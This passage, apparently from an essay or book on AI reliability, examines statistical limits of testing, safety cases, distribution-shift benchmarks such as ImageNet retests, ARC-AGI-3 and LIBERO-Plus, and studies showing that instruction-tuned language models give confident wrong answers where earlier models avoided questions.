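Testing can support a claim about failure rates even if nobody understands how the system works. Suppose a system fails on each case independently with probability p. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

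(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting operations without complications. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can claim only that the risk of death is probably below 3%.

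A developer needs about 30,000 passes in a row to show that a system fails on fewer than one case in 10,000, the target for the highest safety level in IEC 61508 for rarely used equipment. At five minutes per answer, checking them takes 2,500 hours, which many companies could afford. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases. The system also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. A system with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would pass all 30,000 tests only 5% of the time, and one that is ten times better would still fail at least one test about a quarter of the time.

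For aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running together. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar calculation for a system that fails on one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would wait, on average, more than a million years to see a failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units.

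Systems that handle inputs less often take less time to test. In Butler and Finelli's calculation, the system handles ten inputs a second. If it handled one a day and each test still took a tenth of a second, the testing time would drop from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. This might help with an AI system that makes one important decision a day and runs quickly in simulation. But somebody still has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes much longer than running the test.

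Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. People in the United States were driving about 3 trillion miles a year, with 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The report gives three answers to the question of how many miles of testing would be enough:

| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
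|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if no deaths occur | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 500 years |

Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one, or about two months of driving, would be enough to show that they are no more frequent than with human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety against fatal crashes through test-driving alone. Robotaxi companies have since driven far more miles than they had by 2016, but mostly while carrying passengers, so most of that evidence comes from deployment.

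### Debugging, backups and track records

One shortcut engineers have tried is to repair each bug as testing reveals it and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli did this with data on a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% between its first and sixth repairs. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for flight control, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

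Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why fixing bugs improves reliability more and more slowly. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to be found first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

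Another shortcut is to have several programs vote. If three separately written programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, a majority will be wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for every version.

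A feasible test can easily miss such joint failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failures, and testers who then assumed that the versions fail independently would think the system more than 300 times as reliable as it is. The same problem could arise when one language model checks another's answers, because models trained on much of the same text probably share some mistakes.

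A good track record also justifies only limited confidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, she should give it a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have the same confidence in a million hours, she needs either a million failure-free hours or strong prior reasons for confidence. The developer's reputation provides few such reasons. Even if all ten of a company's previous products met their reliability target, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11/12 chance (about 92%) of meeting its own.

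Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulation and the program that marks the answers could be trusted. They also said that the lowest failure rate anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, rejecting the idea, which others had attributed to them, that this limit is fixed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its top safety level but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

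These calculations also assume that the tests are a fair sample of future use. Suppose a hospital's 30,000 test cases include no foreign patients, but one real patient in 1,000 is foreign and the assistant always misreads the names of their drugs. The assistant could pass every test and still have a failure rate at least ten times the limit the tests appeared to establish. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

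Retraining an AI model also resets the count of successful tests, because of the hidden differences between copies that D'Amour and colleagues found.

### Restricting where a system operates

Developers who can't predict future cases can sometimes control them, and several sets of safety rules rely on this.

Car makers use ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. For example, a working camera may miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard groups driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with known hazards by improving the design or by making the system unavailable in certain conditions, such as heavy rain. They look for unknown hazards with simulations and road tests, and then have to argue that the remaining risk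 is acceptable. The calculations above show that those tests can provide only limited support for that argument.

In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. A company seeking approval defines the operating conditions for the whole system and for its machine learning component. It must show that its training and test data cover those conditions, and monitor whether inputs stay within them during use. For a camera that helps pilots land, the conditions might include ranges for distance, brightness and runway slope. Ordinary software can easily check whether an input is within those ranges, but nobody has an equivalent set of ranges for systems that take sentences as input.

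Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical minimums. The appropriate level depends partly on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include the context and conditions of use.

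These requirements do not apply yet. An amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The postponed rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028 (Danish Standards, *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*). One reason for the delay was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply. Until those standards exist, a company has little official guidance on what level of accuracy would be appropriate for, say, emergency triage.

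### The case against general-purpose models

Safety engineers begin with a defined use and list what could go wrong in it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf argues that this doesn't work for general-purpose models, which have no defined use and too many possible uses for anyone to list all the hazards. Testing a model for general properties, such as how often it gives biased or toxic answers, doesn't solve this problem, because the same answer may be harmless in one setting and fatal in another. In later work on military systems, Khlaaf and colleagues also warned that attackers can tamper with training data from the open web.

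Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised the US road safety regulator, compares language models with self-driving cars in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2023). Both estimate what is likely from patterns in past data, and in her view neither can exercise judgement when the situation is uncertain. Their failures are also hard to predict. Some cars, for example, have braked hard for obstacles that weren't there.

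Khlaaf's concern about undefined uses is weaker once a developer picks one use and blocks the others. But Cummings's objection still applies, since self-driving cars already have a narrow use and fail unpredictably within it.

### Confining a general model

The usual reply is that approval should apply to the complete system, which can be much narrower than the model inside it. In the triage example, the hospital could let the assistant read a patient's notes and output only one of five urgency levels. Ordinary software would reject any other output. The hospital could also keep its checklist and let the assistant raise a patient's urgency but never lower it.

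With this design, the assistant could still move the man with mirrored organs up the queue, but it couldn't give the tourist wrong advice about her tablets because it couldn't give advice at all. It could miss an emergency that the checklist also misses, and each patient it moves up by mistake would make others wait longer. But the hospital would have a limited set of outcomes to analyse, and could measure these errors on its own patients.

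A developer can then present the evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. Regulators in the nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries have long used them. The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each has direct evidence. For the triage assistant, the main claim might be that using it causes at most one additional serious delay per 10,000 patients. The smaller claims could be that:

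- the software always enforces the five levels and the rule against lowering urgency
- the assistant wrongly raises at most 2% of patients
- nurses still reassess everyone who has waited more than half an hour
- the patients in the test resemble those who will arrive next year

Engineers could prove the first claim, or come close, because it concerns a small conventional program. The second requires a test of moderate size, and the third requires observing nurses at work. The fourth is the assumption that limits every other route to a guarantee. If it is written down, the hospital at least knows what to monitor and has a reason to stop using the assistant if the patients change.

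Safety cases can also create false confidence, because the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the danger that led to the fire, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work on it.

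Even a careful safety case can't justify a very strong claim with weak evidence. Littlewood and Strigini found that a successful development process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence in a product than either alone, but not dramatically more. That much confidence may be enough for a triage assistant that has to match or improve on overworked staff, but it would not be enough for a model with sole control of an aircraft.

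Confinement also removes some of the benefits of a general model. To make testing easier, the hospital might replace the free-text notes with a form listing 40 common conditions. Situs inversus would probably not be on the form, so nothing in the assistant's input would show that the man's appendix was on the left.

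## Tests on changed data and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can deliberately alter a model's test cases and measure how far its score falls, rather than prove that it will work on changed data. They began doing this systematically with image classifiers, and the early results suggested a simple rule.

### New photographs for old tests

For much of the 2010s, researchers measured progress in image recognition by accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. They used the same test photographs for years, so their models might have become good at those photographs rather than at recognising objects. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by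 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. But the models that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too, and tended to lose slightly less. This suggests that years of reuse had not spoiled the old test, because if they had, the newest models should have lost the most.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern much more widely. Across many network designs, training lengths and amounts of data, a model's accuracy on familiar data closely predicted its accuracy on shifted data. This held for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. When plotted against each other, the two accuracies lay close to a line. This relation was more precise than theory had led the researchers to expect, because bounds like Ben-David and colleagues' allow almost any error after a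 large shift.

Researchers plot each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on shifted data on the vertical axis. They usually stretch both axes near 0% and 100%, because going from 98% to 99% halves the errors while going from 50% to 51% hardly changes them. Then they draw the straight line that comes closest to the points.

Ignoring the stretching, suppose models that score 70% on the old photographs average 55% on the new ones, and models that score 80% average 67%. Each extra point on the old test goes with 1.2 extra points on the new one, so a model that scores 75% on the old photographs should score 61% on the new ones. If it scores 68%, it is seven points above the line. Researchers call this seven-point difference "effective robustness", because the model's score on the old photographs doesn't account for it.

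A line like this helps a buyer choose between models, since the best one on the ordinary test will probably be the best after the shift. But the shift can still lower accuracy considerably. In the example, a model exactly on the line that scores 80% on the ordinary test loses 13 points.

Fitting the accuracy line normally requires correct answers for the shifted data, which a new hospital may not have. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that how often two neural networks give the same answer, right or wrong, also tends to follow a line between familiar and shifted data. Where the accuracy line holds, the two lines nearly coincide. Measuring agreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can fit the agreement line and use it to estimate accuracy.

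### Models above the line

Most early attempts to get above the line achieved little. The clearest exception was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the internet. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with sentences such as "a photo of a banana", so it can be tested on ImageNet without being trained on it. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and compared it with ResNet-101, a classifier trained on ImageNet in the usual way. Both scored 76.2% on the ordinary test. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60.2% and ResNet-101 scored 25.2%.

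It is less clear that CLIP classifies unfamiliar images better than ResNet-101. CLIP's training data almost certainly contained many sketches, so the sketches may have been unfamiliar only to ResNet-101. This doesn't matter to a user who wants sketches classified, but it matters to a hospital with a new scanner, because broad training data helps only if it contains images similar to that scanner's.

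When Radford and colleagues fitted CLIP to ImageNet's own training photographs, its score on the ordinary test rose by 9.2 points, but its average score on the shifted tests fell slightly. A developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have missed that decline.

### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions in 2021. The relation was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 images and for a test of classifying tissue samples from different hospitals. The tissue test is the one closest to high-stakes use, and its result fits D'Amour and colleagues' finding that models with equal scores on ordinary tests can perform differently when the data changes.

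Models that score higher on familiar data can even do worse than others after the shift. According to Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, two common defects in data are enough to cause this: wrong labels on some training examples, and irrelevant details, which the researchers call nuisance features.

If a few healthy patients in an archive of chest X-rays are wrongly labelled "pneumonia", a flexible model can still fit those labels, but only by using some detail that sets the images apart, such as a faint speck near the edge. If such details vary little at the first hospital, relying on them barely reduces accuracy there. At a second hospital, where they vary more, they can turn correct diagnoses into wrong ones. Sanyal and colleagues prove for a simple linear classifier that, under certain conditions on the label noise and the nuisance features, the error after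 such a shift must be large. Medical archives often contain wrong labels, so this is a realistic worry, though the proof doesn't establish how often it happens in large networks.

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues object instead to the choice of tests, arguing that many of these benchmarks are misspecified. For example, the skin-cancer model that relies on doctors' ink marks does well at a second clinic where doctors also draw ink around suspicious moles, and so do other models that use the ink. Models that are more accurate at the first clinic are also more accurate at the second, so the results fall on a line. At a clinic where doctors ink the harmless moles instead, the models that rely most on ink do worst, and the results no longer fall on that line.

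If Salaudeen and colleagues are right, a neat line may mean that the test never changed the misleading feature. The many lines researchers have found would then be weaker evidence of reliability than they appear. A hospital could still use them to compare models for sites similar to those in the test, but it would also have to identify features a model might wrongly rely on and test it on cases where those features suggest the wrong answer.

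### Familiar questions with the answer removed

Researchers have applied the same idea to language models by altering questions the models can already answer. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". In one question, the right response to the patient was "Reassurance", which was no longer among the options after the change. A clinician confirmed that the new option was the right answer for 68 of the questions. The researchers then gave six models both versions of those 68 and prompted the models to reason step by step.

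| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3% to 92.6% | 48.5% to 61.8% | 26.5 to 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The middle three models share a row because the paper's text and table differ on which result belongs to which model. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the two reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

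The altered questions are harder than the originals when the second-best treatment is defensible, because a model has to decide that every remaining option is wrong instead of just finding the best one. Bedi and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a model which truly reasoned through the questions would have kept its score because the medicine hadn't changed. No doctors took the test, so we don't know how many points a person who does reason would lose. The sample is also small, and DeepSeek-R1's drop could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 19 points.

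The result matters for reliability even if it provides little evidence about reasoning. A triage assistant that has to choose from a list of 40 conditions will sometimes see a patient whose condition is not on the list. If it tends to choose the closest match, as most of these models apparently did, it will give a wrong answer when it should have passed the case to a doctor. All six models are now old, and the better results of the two reasoning models suggest that newer ones would lose less accuracy.

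### New questions and shared mistakes

Entirely new questions test whether a model has memorised the old ones, whereas altered questions test whether it depends on the familiar form of an answer. In February 2026, Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik gave five models 50 questions from a published revision book and 50 that the team had written and kept private (*Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, 2026). Each model answered all 100 in English and again in Turkish, for 1,000 answers in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, all with extended reasoning switched on.

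The models got 98.4% of the published questions right and 97.0% of the new ones. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than five points as negligible. The plausible range for the difference ran from 4.1 points worse on the new questions to 1.3 points better, which is within that margin. Memorising the revision book therefore can't explain most of the models' success. An older model, GPT-3.5, had scored 68.2% on comparable material.

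For high-stakes use, though, the error rate matters more than the accuracy. The models got 1.6% of the published questions wrong and 3.0% of the new ones, nearly twice the rate. The difference could easily be chance, but the true gap could also be larger, since the same plausible range includes an error rate on new questions more than three times as high. As Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues acknowledge, a margin of five points is generous when the overall error rate is 2.3%. The new questions covered the same standard genetics as the old ones, so they were new examples of a familiar task.

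There were only 23 errors, on 12 of the 100 questions. Two questions accounted for ten of the errors. Five questions had more than one error, and for each of these questions, all the wrong answers were the same.

One asked for the smallest human chromosome. Chromosomes have numbers that are supposed to run from largest to smallest, which suggests 22, but sequencing has shown that 21 is smaller. Half of the ten answers were 22. The other question asked for a woman's risk of carrying the gene for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Her mother was a carrier, so she began with a chance of 1/2, but she had three healthy sons. A carrier has three healthy sons with a probability of 1/8, and a woman who isn't a carrier has them almost certainly. The chance that she is a carrier is therefore

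(1/2 × 1/8) ÷ (1/2 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/9

Again half of the answers were wrong, and all five gave the same wrong figure.

The evidence for shared errors is limited. Each model saw each question twice, so a question with two errors may involve only one model. The two questions with five errors must each involve at least three models. Three models choosing at random among three wrong options would all pick the same one about one time in nine. But wrong options are rarely equally plausible, so the pattern may be due more to a misleading option in each question than to similar training. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

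Shared errors undermine a popular safeguard, which is to ask several models the same question and call a doctor when they disagree. Suppose three models each get 2% of multiple-choice questions wrong, and each question has three wrong options. If the models' errors are independent and the wrong options are equally likely, all three will agree on a wrong answer for fewer than one question in a million. If half of each model's errors fall on the same questions, with the same wrong option, they will agree on a wrong answer for one question in 100, and no doctor will be called. Voting between conventional programs has the same weakness.

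A developer can reduce the problem by checking answers with something other than a language model, because another language model is a poor check on these particular items. An ordinary calculator program would get the Duchenne risk right every time, and a current database would settle the question about chromosomes.

### Games without instructions

The genetics questions were new examples of a familiar task. ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes closer to a novel task. It consists of small puzzle games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things.

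Earlier versions of the test quickly stopped being novel to models. They used static puzzles, which models received as grids of digits. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper introducing the new test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta while solving one. Those are the colours the test assigns to these digits, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test's name. The Foundation concluded that the model's training data contained many such puzzles.

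It therefore kept most of the new games private and deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. To check that two games differed, the designers asked whether one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two completed it. The statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that each game was solvable by somebody, although a typical person would fail some of them.

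Scores depend on efficiency. For each completed level, the player's score is roughly

(actions taken by a good human player ÷ actions taken by the AI)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and a model that doesn't finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more. Testers stop a model after about five times the number of actions the human took, so a model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would score about 4%. The best score in March was 0.5%, so even the best model failed most levels.

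| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The last three rows follow Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the July score comes from The Decoder, a technology news site.

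The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, between moves the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that, with these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

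ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms. OpenAI contends that a benchmark always measures the surrounding software as well as the model. If OpenAI is right, a good score applies only to one combination of model and software, so a hospital that puts the same model into its own software can't assume it will do as well. The score also depends on how much the model reasons. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's score on the standard setup rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum.

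Scores can also mislead in the other direction when people design software for particular games. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built such software around Claude Opus 4.6 using three of the public games. The software raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one other game but left it at 0% on another.

The rise since March is strong evidence that AI systems can now adapt to unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. We would expect this from Richens and colleagues' theorem about long goals. Developers may have trained their models on similar games after March, as they apparently did with the earlier puzzles, but the differences between the public and private games make this unlikely to explain the whole rise.

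The score does not show how dependable such a system would be elsewhere. A score of 70.3% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra completed every level with about 19% more actions than the human, or that it matched the human on seven games in ten and failed the rest. An operator could tolerate the first much more easily than the second. Even a perfect score on the 55 games in the set used for testing public models would, by the rule of three, be consistent with a failure rate of about 5% on further games of the same kind.

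Mistakes in the games also have minor consequences. A wrong move usually wastes only one action, and some games have an undo button, so trial and error is the right strategy. An AI assistant in a hospital can't find out what an unfamiliar drug does by giving it to a patient. Each game also has fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize says that the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, considers the robustness of the new ability the key unknown. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called the model impressive but expected many problems with open-ended tasks.

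Early impressions of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, are consistent with this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, wrote that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wants. This is one blogger's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, and it concerns an ability the games don't measure. A player who completes a level has by definition reached the right goal, but an assistant can competently complete a task other than the one the user asked for.

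### Robots in rearranged scenes

Researchers can easily change one thing at a time when testing robots. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The best models succeeded about 95% of the time on the standard version of the test, a set of simulated household tasks. The researchers then varied seven things, including the layout of the objects, the camera angle, the arm's starting position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction.

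Modest changes to the camera angle or the robot arm's starting position could reduce the success rate from 95% to below 30%. A person would barely notice some of these changes, and in a real kitchen or warehouse they would happen whenever somebody knocked the camera. Robotics has advanced since then, and Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on Ember-0, a newer robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20%. But a higher average score doesn't show how much a small change in the scene would now affect performance.

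Small changes in wording can throw off language-model agents, but rewording the instruction made little difference to the 2025 models. Fei and colleagues found that these models tended to ignore the instruction completely, so the result doesn't show that they are robust. If a scene always goes with the same task in training, a model can succeed by recognising the scene. A robot that has learned to put the bowl on the plate might then do so however the user phrases the request, and even when the user asks it to leave the bowl alone. To tell whether a robot is robust to rewording or is ignoring the instruction, a tester has to change what the instruction means, keep the scene the same, and check that the robot does something different.

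## Experiments on larger and instruction-tuned models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), a study of 32 models, is the most direct test of how instruction tuning affects reliability.

Early models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, so people didn't use them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, and people began to trust them with arithmetic. An occasional failure on a sum such as 3913 + 92 could then mislead users, who had known not to rely on the early models.

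### How the study worked

The models came from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, from an open research collaboration called BigScience. They ranged from a version of GPT-3 with 350 million weights to GPT-4. Seventeen were base models, and 15 had received instruction tuning or similar training. Nine of the tuned models had an exact base counterpart with the same pre-training, which lets us separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size.

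| Task set | Example | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | Number of carried digits |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | Number of letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 98 km of Altea | Obscurity of the city |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's ratings |
| Text transformation | List a patient's drugs alphabetically, given a case history | Length of the text and amount of change |

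The researchers put each question to the models in 15 natural phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They used simple text-matching rules to sort these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The avoidant category includes replies such as "I can't do that" and output that isn't an answer, such as a rambling continuation of the question.

In the first of two human studies, people recruited online estimated how hard the questions were and tried to answer some. The researchers used the estimates to put all five task sets on one scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people who would probably fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18 and the question about Altea scores 93. In the second study, participants judged whether each of the models' answers was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure.

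The first measure was difficulty concordance, the extent to which a model's failures are concentrated on the questions that humans find difficult. A model that gets the 60 easiest of 100 questions right and fails the other 40 has perfect concordance, so a user can guess in advance when to trust it.

They also measured how often models avoided questions, and prompt stability, which is the chance that an answer stays in the same category when the question is worded differently. Prompt stability averages the chance that a correct answer stays correct and the chance that a non-correct one stays non-correct, so a model can't score well simply by failing at nearly everything.

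### What Zhou and colleagues found

Larger models and instruction-tuned models answered more questions correctly. Tuned models were also less sensitive to changes in wording, which is the study's clearest evidence in favour of instruction tuning. Some base models could do easy tasks only with certain phrasings, so a hospital whose nurses each word questions differently couldn't use them. The improvement was uneven, though. Some phrasings reduced errors on hard questions but increased them on easy ones, so a user who refines a prompt on hard cases may make it worse for easy ones without noticing.

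The results on difficulty were worse. Models generally made more errors as questions got harder, but hardly any questions were so easy that models never got them wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions, after correcting for lucky guesses in the science set. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

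The smallest GPT-3 model avoided many questions, while GPT-4 avoided almost none, and wrong answers replaced much of that avoidance. In a separate comparison that included the matched pairs, tuned models avoided far fewer questions than base models and gave far more wrong answers. Models also did not consistently avoid more questions as difficulty increased, even though avoidance would help most on harder questions.

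People didn't make up for this. In the second human study, participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. They seldom did so on easy sums and many of the anagrams, which are quick to check by, for example, comparing the letters of "quoting" with "ngiotuq". Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions.

### How accuracy and errors can rise together

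The numbers in this table are invented. Each model answers the same 100 questions.

| | Correct | Avoided | Wrong | Wrong share of non-correct | Correct share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 | 20 | 33% | 67% |
| Model B | 70 | 5 | 25 | 83% | 74% |
| Model C | 85 | 1 | 14 | 93% | 86% |

Accuracy rises by 30 points from A to B, but the user also receives five more wrong answers. When B fails, it nearly always gives a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues found this same pattern, which supports the claim in their paper's title.

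Between B and C, the wrong share of non-correct answers rises again, but the number of wrong answers falls to 14. If avoided questions did no harm, a hospital would do better with C than with either of the others. So a rising share alone doesn't show that a model has become less reliable. But C may still not be good enough. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, C scores 85 − 126 = −41.

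Much of the base models' avoidance consisted of output that nobody could interpret as an answer. Users can easily recognise such output, so it is reasonable to count it as less harmful than a plausible mistake. But it isn't evidence that the base models could recognise their limits and that tuning removed this ability. Among the tuned models, more of the remaining avoidance consisted of admissions of ignorance, although this trend was inconsistent.

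The study is therefore strong evidence that tuning between 2020 and 2023 replaced recognisable failures with convincing ones, but much weaker evidence that tuning made models less cautious.

### Objections and informal checks

The paper acknowledges several limits. Most participants were not experts, so a doctor might catch medical errors that they would miss. The researchers didn't know how often people use each phrasing in practice. They also left out models that reason at length before answering or use tools, and a calculator program would remove the addition errors.

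Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024) collected comments from four outside experts. Josep Curto of the Open University of Catalonia called the paper rigorous and expected it to be controversial. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, from the same university, thought the paper was well done but objected that sums, anagrams and geography are particularly hard for language models, and that few people use models for them. This criticism is fair for those three task sets but weaker for the science questions and the text transformations, which resemble ordinary office work.

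Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He tried some of its example questions on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, and found that it did significantly better where GPT-4 had failed.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues informally tested o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and concluded that the problems persisted. For instance, o1-preview correctly unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On some of the hardest tasks, the two o1 models reasoned for 50 to more than 140 seconds before answering incorrectly.

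These checks don't really conflict with Haya Coll's. He retried known failures, while Zhou and colleagues selected examples of new ones, and neither reported how often the models failed. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment on current models, but other researchers have studied abstention closely.

### Questions that models should decline

"My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?" cannot be answered without the dog's weight. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some lacked a necessary fact, while others rested on a false premise or concerned events after the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable mathematics problems by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary ones.

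Model size made almost no difference to how well models abstained, with the 8-billion-weight and 405-billion-weight versions of Llama doing about equally well. The kind of question mattered much more. Models were nearly perfect on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but on MediQ, a set of medical questions, they almost never abstained when they should have.

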